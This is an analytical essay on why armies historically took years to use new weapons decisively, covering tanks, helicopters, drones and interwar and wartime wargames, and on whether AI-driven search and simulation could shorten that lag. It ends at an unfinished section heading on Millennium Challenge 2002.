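# Whether AI shortens the time between having a military capability and using it decisively

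## Why new weapons have often waited years for an effective use

Armed forces have often had a new weapon for years, sometimes decades, before finding a way of fighting that made it decisive. Historians and defence analysts have studied this delay mainly to learn how one country might get through it faster than its rivals. Artificial intelligence (AI) might shorten the delay, because some AI systems can propose battle plans and test them against a simulated enemy far more often than a human staff could. How much time this would save depends on what armed forces were doing during the delay. The tank is a useful first example because its dates are well known and several armies had access to the same machine but used it very differently.

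### The tank from 1916 to 1940

The British army first sent tanks into battle on 15 September 1916, at Flers-Courcelette, late in the Somme campaign. According to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, the army earmarked 49 tanks for the attack, 32 reached the start line and 18 went into action. The National Army Museum's *Game changer* reports that only 15 reached no-man's-land. The tanks went ahead of the infantry in twos and threes to destroy machine-gun posts. Many of their crews had never seen a battle. The attack gained about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front.

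In November 1917, at Cambrai, the British tried again with nearly five hundred tanks and supporting aircraft, and broke the German line along a twelve-kilometre front within hours. Krepinevich (1994) writes in *Cavalry to Computer* that the success surprised the senior British commanders, who had made no plan to exploit it. Tanks also broke down, and the wireless sets of the day were unreliable, hard to carry and limited in range.

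Britain and France came out of the First World War well ahead of Germany in tanks. Corum (1994), in *A Clash of Military Cultures*, puts French wartime production at 4,300 tanks, more than any other power's, while Germany never fielded more than a few dozen. In 1926 the British army rehearsed something close to the German attack of 1940. On manoeuvres on Salisbury Plain, an armoured force drove 25 miles into the defending side's territory and wrecked its position. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a study for the RAND research institute, reports that two British writers, J.F.C. Fuller and B.H. Liddell Hart, argued for an army built around all-tank units, but the army's leaders refused because the change would have upset too much of the existing structure of regiments. It also reports that the French leadership, mindful of the casualties of 1914–1918, chose a defensive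 strategy that had no place for tanks on the offensive.

German observers had watched the Salisbury Plain manoeuvres and carried the lesson home. Their own army had hardly any tanks to practise with, because the victors of 1918 had stripped it of weapons, and it used wooden models in exercises instead. It had also set 57 committees, with more than 200 senior officers, to work out what had gone wrong in the First World War. The Office of Net Assessment's *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010), a report for the Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition, dates the German army's training in mobile armoured warfare to 1929–30. That was well before it had good tanks. ("RMA" stands for "revolution in military affairs", a common name for a fundamental change in how wars are fought.)

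When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks against well over 3,000 French ones. Hundley rates the French tanks as both better and more numerous. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, says the same of the French and British tanks combined, while Krepinevich calls the two sides roughly equal.

The Germans had a better way of using their tanks. Corum notes that all German tanks had radios, while only France's heavy tanks did. German commanders could therefore redirect a formation on the move. Krepinevich writes that both sides had modern radios, which is true of the two armies as a whole but misleading about their tanks. The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* attributes the difference to the foresight of the tank general Heinz Guderian, who had deliberately ordered the radios.

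The Germans also concentrated their tanks in panzer divisions, which combined armour with infantry, artillery and engineers. According to Hundley, the French spread theirs more or less evenly across the army as mobile fire support for the infantry. That overstates the contrast a little, because Corum counts several French armoured and motorised divisions. Finally, Guderian had a clear idea of how to use the tanks. They would break through at one point, then keep driving into the enemy's rear without waiting for the infantry to catch up. His corps broke through at Sedan on 13–14 May and reached the English Channel on 20 May. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

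Popular versions of this story understate the roles of equipment and luck. The Germans had better equipment in the air. Corum puts the French air force about three years behind in developing and deploying aircraft, and calls the gap catastrophic. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, argues that the German victory was not inevitable. HistoryNet's review of the book describes a campaign full of chance and confusion on both sides, which the Germans won through superior doctrine despite inferior armour. Even the German high command had not fully accepted the idea behind the campaign. It had rejected a series of memoranda from the staff officer Erich von Manstein proposing a plan of this kind, and its final orders of February 1940 moved the main attack to the Ardennes but still left out the independent dash to the Channel.

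### Measuring the delay

The *exploitation lag* is the time from a technology being usable by a military to its first decisive use. For the tank, the lag was 24 years if counted from 1916 to 1940, but both dates are debatable. The tanks of 1916 could barely cross a battlefield, so a stricter count might start with the manoeuvres of 1926, which gives 14 years. The end date could also be earlier. Tanks took part in the Allied attack at Amiens on 8 August 1918, which Corum describes as the offensive that decisively broke the German front. That could count as the tank's first decisive use if supporting the infantry is enough. The 24-year figure uses a narrower standard, under which armoured forces had to decide a whole campaign.

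Other weapons had similar lags. Hundley reckons that inventors had essentially finished the machine gun by the 1870s, about 40 years before it dominated a European battlefield in September 1914. The US Navy began experimenting with aircraft in 1910 and needed almost three decades to develop carrier warfare fully. The atomic bomb is the main exception, with about four years from the start of development to use. Analysts picked these famous cases after the event, so they are weak evidence about the average weapon. Hundley thinks there are probably as many failed revolutions as successful ones. One failure was the nuclear-powered aircraft, whose engine was too heavy to fly.

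### Krepinevich's four elements

The best-known account of why weapons alone change so little is Krepinevich's. He counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the longbow to nuclear weapons. In each, he argues, armed forces gained a dramatic increase in effectiveness, often tenfold or more, and each had four elements:

- *Technological change*: the underlying advances. For the tank these included better engines, armour and radio.
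- *Systems development*: turning the advances into equipment that works in the field, such as a tank with a reliable engine, a useful gun and a radio.
- *Operational innovation*: finding a new way to fight with that equipment, such as the deep armoured breakthrough.
- *Organisational adaptation*: building units, staffs and careers that can carry out the new way of fighting. The panzer division is the standard example.

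Krepinevich holds that each element is necessary but not sufficient. He also observes that in most of his cases all the major powers got the new technology fairly quickly. The losers usually failed at the third and fourth elements.

An *operational concept* is a specific idea of how to combine forces and weapons to achieve a military aim, whereas *doctrine* is the way of fighting that a force has officially adopted, trained for and organised around. Fuller and Liddell Hart had an operational concept for the tank in the 1920s, but the British army never made it doctrine. An army can also have a doctrine for a weapon but get the concept wrong. Between the wars, the US Army treated tanks mainly as support for infantry and, Hundley notes, gave them low-velocity guns that left them outmatched by German tanks.

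Krepinevich's four elements work better as a checklist than as a tested theory. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia*, a sceptical essay, points out that the label "revolution in military affairs" covers at least three things: the arrival of a single technology such as gunpowder, a change in how a state organises its resources for war, as in Napoleon's time, and a new way of combining several technologies. Krepinevich's scheme best fits the third, which includes the tank. The Office of Net Assessment listed at least 30 factors that affect the speed of such changes and found little research that measures any of them.

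### Why gradual improvement can have an abrupt effect

If all four elements are necessary, a weapon can improve for years without much effect on the outcome of a war. Suppose each element is scored from 0 to 10, and a force is only as effective as its lowest score. An army with 8 for technology, 7 for systems, 2 for its operational concept and 1 for organisation has an effectiveness of 1. Better engines might raise the technology score to 9, but effectiveness would stay at 1. If the army then found a good concept and reorganised around it, raising the last two scores to 7, its effectiveness would rise to 7 with the same tanks. Real armies can benefit from a weapon before all the elements are in place, as at Cambrai, where tanks brought a large local success with no proper plan behind them. But when several elements are necessary, the benefit still tends to come late and all at once.

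Krepinevich compares the process to water, which cools steadily and then turns to ice at a particular temperature. The comparison is apt, but it leaves out a second cause of abruptness, which is that wars are rare. In peacetime nobody can observe how well a new way of fighting works against a determined enemy, so confidence in it lags behind its real value. Hundley found that the value of such innovations often stays in dispute until a battle first proves it. Some French, British and German generals went on doubting the armoured breakthrough for days after Guderian had reached the Channel, and many American admirals doubted the aircraft carrier until the Battle of Midway in June 1942. An innovation may have been ready for some time before a battle reveals it, so the change looks more sudden than it was.

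A third cause lies with the defender. French defences in 1940 depended on infantry and artillery holding prepared positions. Once armoured columns were behind those positions, most of the defences lost their value at once, including parts of the line the Germans had not attacked. A modest improvement by the attacker can therefore change the result greatly.

### Whether the delay was a search for ideas

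Armed forces may have spent most of those years looking for an effective way to use the new weapon. If so, machines that search faster could remove much of the delay. But a faster search would leave most of the delay in place if the time went mostly on something else, such as persuading generals, retraining officers or building equipment.

The history of the machine gun suggests that an effective use can be delayed either because armies haven't thought of it or because they won't adopt it. In 1870 the French army mounted machine guns on artillery carriages and placed them with the field guns, where the longer-ranged Prussian artillery destroyed them before they could fire. Most European armies had not thought of giving the guns to the infantry for direct fire at men crossing open ground. An AI system that tested many uses for the weapon might have found this one quickly. By the 1880s, British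 colonial forces in Africa had found the right use, but the army at home still did not prepare to fight a European war that way. Hundley attributes this to military culture, since British officers thought of the machine gun as a weapon for use against Africans and unfit for a war between gentlemen.

The evidence on the tank suggests that the search for an effective use was probably not the main cause of delay. Krepinevich credits the German victory mainly to intellectual breakthroughs, but also to the organisational flexibility that let the Germans act on them. The British had written down much the same idea, and tested it successfully, fourteen years before the fall of France. The Office of Net Assessment found that new concepts emerged in as few as five years between the world wars, but that a complete change would have taken 30 to 40 years without the pressure of war. It names the time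 needed to equip the force as a key constraint. Pressure could greatly shorten the steps after search, though. The US Army had one partly equipped armoured regiment in 1940 and sixteen armoured divisions by 1944, once the Germans had shown what such divisions could do and Congress was paying for them. Most of the lag may therefore come from validation, adoption and fielding, which can go quickly when people are frightened enough.

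Long before AI, militaries had ways to look for effective uses of new weapons without fighting a war. A *wargame* is an exercise in which opposing players make decisions and rules or umpires determine the results. A *simulation* is a computer model that plays out a military action, with or without human decisions. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office had commissioned Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* a decade before its 2002 publication, suggested in the foreword that war games, field exercises and experimental units could help identify promising innovations. AI systems can act as players in a wargame, or run a simulation many thousands of times with a different plan each time.

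The answer matters to a wider debate about advanced AI. In that debate, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on its length. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the second term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a faster takeoff would make the first project to build a superintelligent machine more likely to gain such a lead.

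If AI removed most of the delay between having a military capability and using it effectively, a country with a lead in AI might turn its existing forces into a decisive advantage within months, before its rivals understood what had changed. If the delay comes mainly from persuading people, training them and building what they need, the same lead would shift the balance of power over years, giving rivals time to respond.

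## The four stages of the delay and how much each contributes

The work people do during the exploitation lag falls into four stages: search, validation, adoption and fielding. These stages are more useful for estimating how long each part of the lag takes than Krepinevich's four elements, which don't show how long each element takes to acquire.

### What happens in each stage

*Search* means generating candidate operational concepts. It starts with a usable technology and a military problem, and it ends with a concept specific enough to test. An army can test "land a battalion behind the enemy in waves, with armed helicopters firing on the landing ground just before it lands," but "move troops by helicopter" is too vague. Search stalls when officers treat a new machine as a slightly better version of an old one, or when the few who understand it have no time or permission to experiment.

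*Validation* means finding out which candidate concepts would work against a real enemy, with evidence strong enough to act on. It stalls in peacetime because the evidence has to come from exercises, models and other people's wars, and is therefore easy to dispute. In the RAND study *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments*, Stockfisch (1994) complained that the US Army relied on simulations without checking them against field data. Some of the inputs to its models came from other unchecked models.

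*Adoption* is an organisation's decision to change its doctrine, budgets and careers. It needs evidence and a sponsor powerful enough to act on that evidence, and it produces orders, money and posts. Adoption stalls because somebody usually loses by it. A branch gives up part of its budget, or a rival service claims the job. Many inventions never get through this stage, and people in defence procurement call the gap between invention and adoption the "valley of death". *Accelerating Military Innovation* (Dougherty, 2020) describes how Israel tries to bridge this gap by lending working prototypes to active units. The units' reports improve the equipment, and the trials win it supporters in the army.

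*Fielding* turns the decision into forces that can carry out the concept. Factories have to build the equipment, crews have to learn to use it, and whole units have to practise together. Production capacity and training time typically limit how fast this happens.

The stages overlap and can repeat. Planners return to search after a failed test, and fielding reveals unforeseen problems. Concept work can also begin before the technology is ready, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes of the aircraft carrier. The lag is therefore only roughly the sum of its stages, because adding them up counts some years twice and can miss years when nobody works on the concept. It seems fairest to count those idle years as part of adoption, since the concept is usually waiting for a decision.

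### Helicopter air assault

In the Korean War (1950–53) the US Army used helicopters mainly to evacuate the wounded. In April 1954 Major General James Gavin proposed a new way of fighting with them in the *Harper's* article "Cavalry, and I Don't Mean Horses". He argued that armies tied to the roads could no longer do the cavalry's old jobs of scouting, screening and blocking an enemy's movements, and that aircraft could restore them.

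Officers at the Army's aviation school began turning this into something testable in 1956, working mostly in off-duty hours and at weekends. Stockfisch recounts how Colonel Jay Vanderpool's team fixed two machine guns and some rocket rails to the smallest helicopter available. They borrowed gun sights from the Navy. They first fired the weapons from a low wooden platform because they worried the recoil would damage the airframe. They then organised volunteers into an air cavalry company and wrote a manual modelled on a 1936 cavalry manual. By 1957 they were giving demonstrations to visitors from other headquarters. By Vanderpool's account, a demonstration in Texas won over the Army's chief of staff.

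The Army still had no plan to build such a force. The Air Force contested most of the Army's flying, and earlier rulings by civilian officials had limited the weight of Army aircraft and how far beyond the front they could fly. Better helicopters with turbine engines had also not yet arrived.

In April 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a new review of Army aviation and suggested people by name to direct it. The review board, led by Lieutenant General Hamilton Howze and known as the Howze Board, reported in less than four months. Its field tests used more than 11,000 flying hours in under six weeks. In one test, an infantry company with enough helicopters to lift a single platoon crossed four miles of wooded mountains and attacked within an hour. The same move on foot would have taken a day. The board recommended converting five of the Army's sixteen active divisions,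 and the Air Force set up its own board to refute it.

The Army created a test division in February 1963. It trained one battalion first and then larger units, according to *Transforming the Force* (2017), Thomas Graves's study for the U.S. Army War College. When supply units could not keep pace with the combat units, the division began using helicopters to set up forward points for refuelling and rearming, so the search for methods continued during fielding. In autumn 1964 the division spent four weeks manoeuvring against the 82nd Airborne Division, whose commander saw great potential in the concept but thought some of the techniques too dangerous for real combat. The test division became the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile) in July 1965, sailed for Vietnam that summer and fought its first major battle in the Ia Drang valley in November.

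Army doctrine still lagged behind the tests. Edward Rowny, who had run the board's field tests, recalls in his *Engineer Memoirs* that after returning from Vietnam in June 1963, he recruited 15 officers from each place to merge the two sets of results into manuals. But Graves finds that many techniques from the 1963–64 tests did not enter the Army's field manual until 1967.

The lag was 15 years, counting from the start of the Korean War to the battle of the Ia Drang. Search took four of those years if it ended with Gavin's article, or seven if it ended with Vanderpool's company and manual, so its share was between a quarter and a half. Counting from the 1940s, when the first military helicopters could lift little more than their crews, would lengthen both the lag and the search. It is also generous to count Ia Drang as decisive use. The Americans won the fight at the first landing zone,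 but one battalion lost 79 men killed there, and the United States went on to lose the war. The battle was decisive mainly for the argument about helicopters. Stockfisch thinks the tests of 1962–65 were too rushed to have settled that argument, and that the Army could have begun a proper programme of trials in the mid-1950s.

### Armed drones

The dates for armed drones depend even more on judgement. American engineers fired a missile from a converted target drone in 1971, but little came of it. The usual starting point is the Predator, which first flew in 1994 and went to the Balkans as an unarmed spy plane in 1995. The US Air Force test-fired missiles from one in early 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October. The lag from the 1995 deployment to the first armed use in combat was about six years.

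Adoption came after first use and took much longer. Haelig notes in *Contemporary American Military Innovation* that the Air Force eventually created two career fields for drone operations and offered incentives to pilots who switched from manned aircraft. He also doubts how much the wars after 2001 could prove about drones. The enemies in Afghanistan and Iraq could do little against aircraft, so success there was weak evidence of how drones would perform in a war with a major power. By a stricter standard, the first decisive use might be Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenian forces in 2020, when drones destroyed large numbers of tanks and air-defence systems, which would make the lag 25 years.

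Ukraine's small drones followed a different course. Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes units using commercial drones in 2022 as a stopgap against larger Russian forces. Volunteers and front-line units tried out tactics in combat, and those that worked attracted money and official support. In February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. By 2025 the country was producing hundreds of thousands of drones a year.

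| Stage | Helicopter air assault (US) | Armed drones (US) | Small drones (Ukraine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1950–57 | 1995–2000 | from 2022 |
| Validation | 1956–65 | from 2001 | from 2022, in combat |
| Adoption | 1962–65 | 2001 to the 2010s | 2022–24 |
| Fielding | 1963–65 | 2001 to the 2010s | 2022–25 |

Zhuiko counts about two years from full-scale invasion to the new branch. That is fast, but it leaves out much of the preparation. Civilian companies had spent years making small drones cheap and easy to fly, and Ukraine had been at war in the east since 2014. Creating a new branch also shows only that an army has adopted an idea, not that the idea was decisive. The strongest evidence of a decisive effect comes from the Black Sea, where Ukrainian drone boats helped destroy or damage a large part of the Russian fleet and forced important ships to leave Crimea.

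### Why wartime lags can be shorter

The German army's infiltration tactics went through all four stages in three years. In March 1915 the army formed an experimental assault detachment to find a way through the trenches. Captain Willy Rohr took command later that year, and under him the detachment developed small squads with grenades and portable heavy weapons that could fight their way forward without waiting for a whole line of infantry. Assault battalions spread the methods in 1916. The Germans used them on a larger scale at Riga and Caporetto in 1917, issued a new attack manual in January 1918, and retrained dozens of divisions over the winter. Their offensive of 21 March 1918 advanced up to 40 miles in about two weeks, while gains on the western front in the preceding years had rarely exceeded a few miles.

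Haelig gives some reasons for the difference. In wartime, an army can test a concept where it means to use it, and has little time to put off a decision. Casualties also open up posts for officers with new ideas. But infiltration tactics were unusually easy to field, since most of the weapons already existed and the main job was retraining men. The helicopter division needed 434 aircraft and people to fly and maintain them, which war alone would not have produced in a few months. The German offensive also gained a lot of ground but did not win the war.

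### What causes the delay

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen attributes most of the peacetime delay to adoption. He argues that respected senior officers must first work out how the next war could be won and what new tasks that would involve. They must then open a path to promotion for the younger officers who master those tasks. The change is secure only when those officers run the service, which takes about a generation. In two of his cases, British naval aviation before the Second World War and the US Army's counterinsurgency training under President Kennedy, the change had backers outside the service but failed because officers who specialised in the new work had poor promotion prospects.

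The delay for the helicopter was shorter than a generation, perhaps because the Army taught officers who already had rank to fly instead of waiting for young pilots to be promoted. Howze, for example, had joined the horse cavalry in 1930 and learned to fly only after becoming the first director of Army aviation in the mid-1950s.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) also attributes the delay to adoption. It argues that armed services seldom reform themselves, so change tends to wait until a foreign threat alarms civilian leaders and they step in with the help of dissident officers. Posen's best-known example is British air defence in the late 1930s. Rosen replies that the Royal Air Force had already built the system of command and warning that made radar easy to absorb. He thinks civilians can speed up a change that is under way but rarely start one, because they do not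 control who gets the senior posts.

The helicopter case partly supports each of them. Army officers had done the searching before McNamara took an interest, which fits Rosen's view. But McNamara's orders came about five years after Vanderpool's first demonstrations, and the test division followed only ten months later. The Army seems to have needed a civilian to end the delay.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) is about how innovations spread between states, and emphasises two requirements. The first is money, which mostly affects fielding. The second is *organisational capital*, a force's capacity to change itself, which mostly affects adoption. Horowitz judges this capacity by factors such as the organisation's age, how much it experiments and how narrowly it defines its main task. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation, and few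 navies have mastered them. Applying the theory to the first country to use a weapon extends it, but the extension is natural because that country also needs money and organisational capital.

Horowitz and Shira Pindyck later developed a framework with three stages: invention, incubation and implementation. Invention roughly covers the new technology and the search for a use, incubation covers validation, and implementation covers adoption and fielding. The framework helps date a case, but it doesn't identify one stage as the cause of delay.

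None of these writers treats a shortage of ideas as the main problem. But they all study organisations and politics, so they were likely to find causes there. Rosen does give validation a large role in wartime. He thinks armed forces at war often learn slowly because they measure the wrong thing. In the Second World War, American submarine crews gave up their pre-war methods and learned to sink merchant ships, partly because the navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones. But the navy was much slower to understand how the sinkings were affecting Japan's economy.

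Zhuiko argues that Rosen's timetable belongs to the industrial age, when research was centralised and testing slow. Ukraine's experience shows that major change in wartime can take less than a generation. It is weaker evidence about peacetime, because the threat to the country's survival removed many of the usual reasons to delay.

### What speeding up one stage would save

Suppose a lag of 20 years consists of 4 years of search, 5 of validation, 7 of adoption and 4 of fielding. This split is illustrative and treats the stages as if they ran one after another.

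| What becomes faster | Search | Validation | Adoption | Fielding | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Search, 100 times | 0.04 | 5 | 7 | 4 | about 16 |
| Search and validation, 10 times each | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | about 12 |
| All four, 10 times each | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2 |

Making search a hundred times faster saves less time than making both search and validation ten times faster, because search took only 4 of the 20 years, and even instant search would leave 16. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 for programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Making search a hundred times faster (p = 0.2, s = 100) therefore makes the whole process about 1.25 times faster.

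The time saved by faster search depends heavily on how much of the delay search takes up. In the helicopter case, instant search would have saved four to seven of the 15 years, a larger share than in the illustration. If search had taken 12 years out of 20, making it a hundred times faster would cut the total to about eight years.

Repeated rounds of search and validation complicate the sum further. Suppose the 9 years spent on these two stages consisted of four rounds, each with a year of search and 15 months of validation. Better first ideas might cut the four rounds to two, which would save four and a half years even if each round took as long as before. But a machine that produced a hundred times as many candidates could lengthen validation, because someone would have to decide which ones to test in the field.

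Amdahl's law also assumes that speeding up one stage does not affect the others, which is doubtful here because adoption depends partly on how convincing the evidence is. In early 1965 the Army's test division was nearing the end of its trials and expected to disband. Stockfisch thinks a decision on its future would have been difficult and controversial. Then the Army needed a division for the Central Highlands of Vietnam, found that none of its others suited the terrain, and sent this one. Better validation might sometimes speed adoption similarly without a war, though an opponent with a budget to protect can resist even very good evidence.

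### The missing failures

Nearly all the lags that historians have measured are for innovations that eventually succeeded. If nobody has yet found a weapon's best use, historians can't measure its lag because it has no end date. The average measured lag may therefore be much shorter than the expected lag for a new technology.

There are also few recorded cases of armies adopting an idea and then regretting it. Rosen found no clear American example of a bad innovation. A possible one is the Pentomic division, which the US Army introduced in the mid-1950s. It replaced the infantry division's three regiments with five smaller battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. Stockfisch reports that field tests of the first such divisions exposed poor mobility and communications, and that each commander had too many units to control. The Army dropped the design in 1961. It had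 adopted and fielded the division quickly but did much of the validation afterwards, so the change would look like a success if judged only by time to adoption.

The missing cases could also distort estimates of how much each stage contributes to the delay. When an organisation rejects a good idea, its inventor often leaves memoranda and angry memoirs that let historians find and date the quarrel, but a failure to think of the idea leaves no record. Historians may therefore have given too much weight to adoption and too little to search.

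## How well wargames and simulations have discovered new doctrine

The record of wargames played without AI is the best available test of whether gaming can shorten search and validation. Historians credit two naval programmes with finding methods that later worked in war. Two other famous games are usually remembered as failures, although in both someone found the danger and the organisers overruled the result.

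### The Naval War College games

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College taught mainly through wargames. Students played both sides and wrote orders as they would at sea. Umpires moved the ships on a chart and worked out the results from a rule book. The 1923 rules ran to 110 pages and covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. The detail slowed play. Jon Scott Logel of the college says in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution online discussion, that umpires in the 1930s could need 57 minutes to settle three minutes of fighting. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the navy's plan for war with Japan.

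*Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2017), a history that the US Navy commissioned, argues that the navy used war games to test new ideas as well as to teach officers. The games were most useful for aircraft carriers, because aircraft were changing too fast for experience at sea to be much of a guide. They showed that a carrier force would lose aircraft at a very high rate, so the navy set up programmes to train enough replacement pilots, which Japan did not do. A student, Roscoe MacFall, used the games to devise a circular formation of escorts around the most valuable ships. Another student, Chester Nimitz, later persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

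The games also showed that bombs would often put flight decks out of action, so the navy designed decks that crews could repair quickly. Friedman blames the lack of such decks for the absence of Japan's two best carriers from the Battle of Midway in June 1942, but that explains the absence of only one. The other was undamaged but had lost too much of its air group, according to Hanson's *Improving Operational Wargaming* (2016), a study written at the US Army's staff college. Its absence better supports the lesson about replacement pilots.

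The navy needed real ships to answer some questions, and between 1923 and 1940 it held 21 large exercises called Fleet Problems. Games could suggest that the strength of an air attack depended on how many aircraft a carrier could get into the air together, but they couldn't show how quickly a deck crew could launch and land them. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had studied at Newport, worked on this aboard the navy's first carrier, the *Langley*. In a few years the ship went from operating fewer than fifteen aircraft to more than forty. By Friedman's account, this work is why three American carriers at Midway operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

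In the Fleet Problem of January 1929, Reeves detached the carrier *Saratoga* and one cruiser from the battleships to raid the Panama Canal. The aircraft took off before dawn and reached the canal, which showed that a fast carrier could operate without the battleships. But the bombs were imaginary, so umpires had to decide what they would have destroyed. They ruled that the raid had wrecked two sets of locks and that the enemy had sunk the *Saratoga*.

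Exercises at sea cost so much that the organisers had to make sure the two fleets met, whereas in the games at Newport they could miss each other. In one game of the mid-1930s, the American fleet slipped away to the north and the Japanese commander spent weeks looking for it, which showed how much scouting would matter in the Pacific. The college and the fleet also corrected each other, as ideas from the games went into the Fleet Problems and measurements from the sea went back into the games' rule book.

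### From a game result to a war plan

The most influential game was the Big Game of 1933. The US Navy planned to steam straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and defeat the Japanese fleet. In the game the Americans won the battle, as they usually did, but most of their battleships had damage below the waterline. Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who evaluated the games, pointed out that the nearest dry docks were thousands of miles away. The Japanese could go home for repairs while the American ships sank at anchor. He compared the result with those of earlier years and sent a report to the Chief of Naval Operations, who changed the plan to a step-by-step advance, seizing island bases on the way. The United States fought the Pacific war in much this way.

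However, the games had revealed the problem much earlier. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel 2006) notes that games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed the need for island bases, and that supporters of the direct advance held out until the mid-1930s. The navy took perhaps a decade to accept the answer the games had produced.

Acceptance also depended on who was in charge. William Pratt, a former president of the college, was Chief of Naval Operations for most of the period from 1930 to 1934. When his staff asked the college how to design the next carriers, it replied with statistics from its 1930 games. In 1934 the navy moved the college from the Chief's office to its school system and stopped asking for such advice. The shipbuilding programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers.

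By then the games had reached the navy another way, through officers who had attended the college. These included all but one of the navy's admirals at the start of the war. One of them, Raymond Spruance, was a cruiser specialist who commanded carriers successfully at Midway. An essay for the Hoover Institution argues that the games influenced the navy mainly through such officers, because its traditional leaders often dismissed the results.

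It is hard to say how much credit the games deserve for the victory. Friedman thinks their contribution was enormous and perhaps decisive. StrategyPage's review of the book, though favourable, lists other possible causes, including Admiral William Moffett's long tenure as head of naval aviation. The games also had important gaps. The college did not know how good Japan's torpedoes were. It also never played a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which became one of the most damaging campaigns of the war. It probably left this out because its scenarios assumed that Britain and other powerful neutrals would have ships in the area.

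### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

In January 1942 the Royal Navy sent Gilbert Roberts to Liverpool to find out how German U-boats were sinking so many ships in Atlantic convoys. Roberts had learned wargaming at the navy's tactical school in Portsmouth in the 1930s, according to Sky HISTORY, and had left the service in 1938 with tuberculosis. Most of the staff of the new Western Approaches Tactical Unit came from the Women's Royal Naval Service (the Wrens). They moved model ships across a linoleum floor painted with squares.

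The unit began by replaying real attacks from the escorts' reports. Many escort commanders assumed that U-boats fired from outside the convoy, so one well-regarded response, called Buttercup, sent the escorts outwards to search. But torpedoes had hit ships in the middle columns, and when the team plotted the times and positions, a shot from inside the convoy made more sense. Roberts concluded that a U-boat approached from behind at night on the surface, where the escorts' underwater sound detectors could hardly find it. It slipped between the columns, fired at close range, then dived and let the convoy pass overhead. Searching outwards, as Buttercup required, therefore took the escorts away from the U-boat.

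The team responded with a manoeuvre called Raspberry. At a single signal, the escorts turned together and searched the water close around and behind the convoy, where the U-boat would be trying to escape. The command adopted it within weeks of Roberts's arrival. The escorts already had the weapons and crews for it, so the command had to do little more than teach them the manoeuvre.

The unit's other job was to train officers, who came to Liverpool between voyages for a short course and played out convoy battles on the floor. *Wargaming in the Atlantic War*, a post on an enthusiasts' forum, gives the usual figure of 5,000 officers trained. That figure indicates how widely the tactics spread, but it isn't evidence that they worked.

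The case for the unit's tactics rests largely on the battle for convoy ONS 5 in the spring of 1943, in which escorts using them fought about 30 U-boats. The Naval Review's *A Game of Birds and Wolves*, a review of a book about the unit, reports that the British and German commanders each thought this battle a turning point. The Germans sank about a dozen ships but lost at least six U-boats. However, the escorts also had radar that could find surfaced submarines in the fog on the worst night. By then the Allies also had more escorts and aircraft, and were reading many German signals. A comparison of trained and untrained escort groups in the same months would be much stronger evidence than one battle. The Raspberry tactic probably still helped, because it corrected a clear mistake about where to look for U-boats.

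### The Japanese games before Midway

In the first days of May 1942, the Japanese fleet gamed its plan to capture Midway and destroy the American carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, was the chief umpire. In the best-known incident, bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank, but it was back in the next game. American aircraft sank both ships in the real battle a month later.

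The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) and Rubel both defend the ruling, even though it looks like wilful blindness. Bombers flying level at high altitude very rarely hit a moving warship. In the real battle they dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and all missed, while dive-bombers from the American carriers did the damage. The dice had produced roughly the right losses but from the wrong kind of attack, so a staff that accepted the result might have prepared for the wrong threat.

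The umpires made a worse mistake elsewhere in the game. According to Hanson, the officer playing the Americans attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank, but the umpires ruled the move impossible, put the American carriers somewhere else and replayed the turn. Yamamoto then asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers surprised it while its aircraft were away bombing Midway. A staff officer answered with a slogan that meant roughly "we'll wipe them out". Yamamoto ordered the force to keep half of its bombers armed to attack ships. On the day of the battle, the force's commander began rearming these bombers for another strike on Midway before he learned that American carriers were nearby.

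The game had therefore produced the idea that mattered, but the planners did not accept it. Rubel thinks they ignored it because the whole plan depended on surprise and they had no time to start again. They did not add more search aircraft in the direction of the threat. The Japanese navy did sometimes abandon a plan because of a game. In February 1942 it dropped a proposed offensive towards India, which Ugaki had favoured, after a game went badly. The Midway plan was harder to stop, because Yamamoto had staked his authority on it and the operation was only weeks away.

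Much of this story comes from one book, by the naval airman Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. The museum calls Fuchida the only eyewitness to describe the dice being overruled, and lists several false claims in his accounts of the war. Hanson notes that Okumiya was one of the umpires, so the book had two witnesses. Neither was impartial, since they wrote after a catastrophic defeat and criticized the commanders who had led them into it.

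### Millennium Challenge 2002

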